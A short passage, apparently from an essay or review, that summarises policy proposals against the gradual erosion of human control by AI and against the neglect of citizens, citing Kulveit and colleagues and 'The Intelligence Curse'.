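The proposals for preventing erosion are the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major decisions AI makes, taxing AI revenue and building AI delegates to represent individual citizens, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Rules that keep people in charge would mean giving up some of AI's benefits, so companies would try to get around them, and a country that adopted them alone could fall behind.

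Neglect of citizens is the easiest danger to prepare for, because Norway already offers a model. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes either a public fund that owns part of highly automated companies and must pay citizens a fixed share, or a constitutional duty on governments to meet basic needs. Voters would have the best chance of winning either one while their governments still need their work and taxes.
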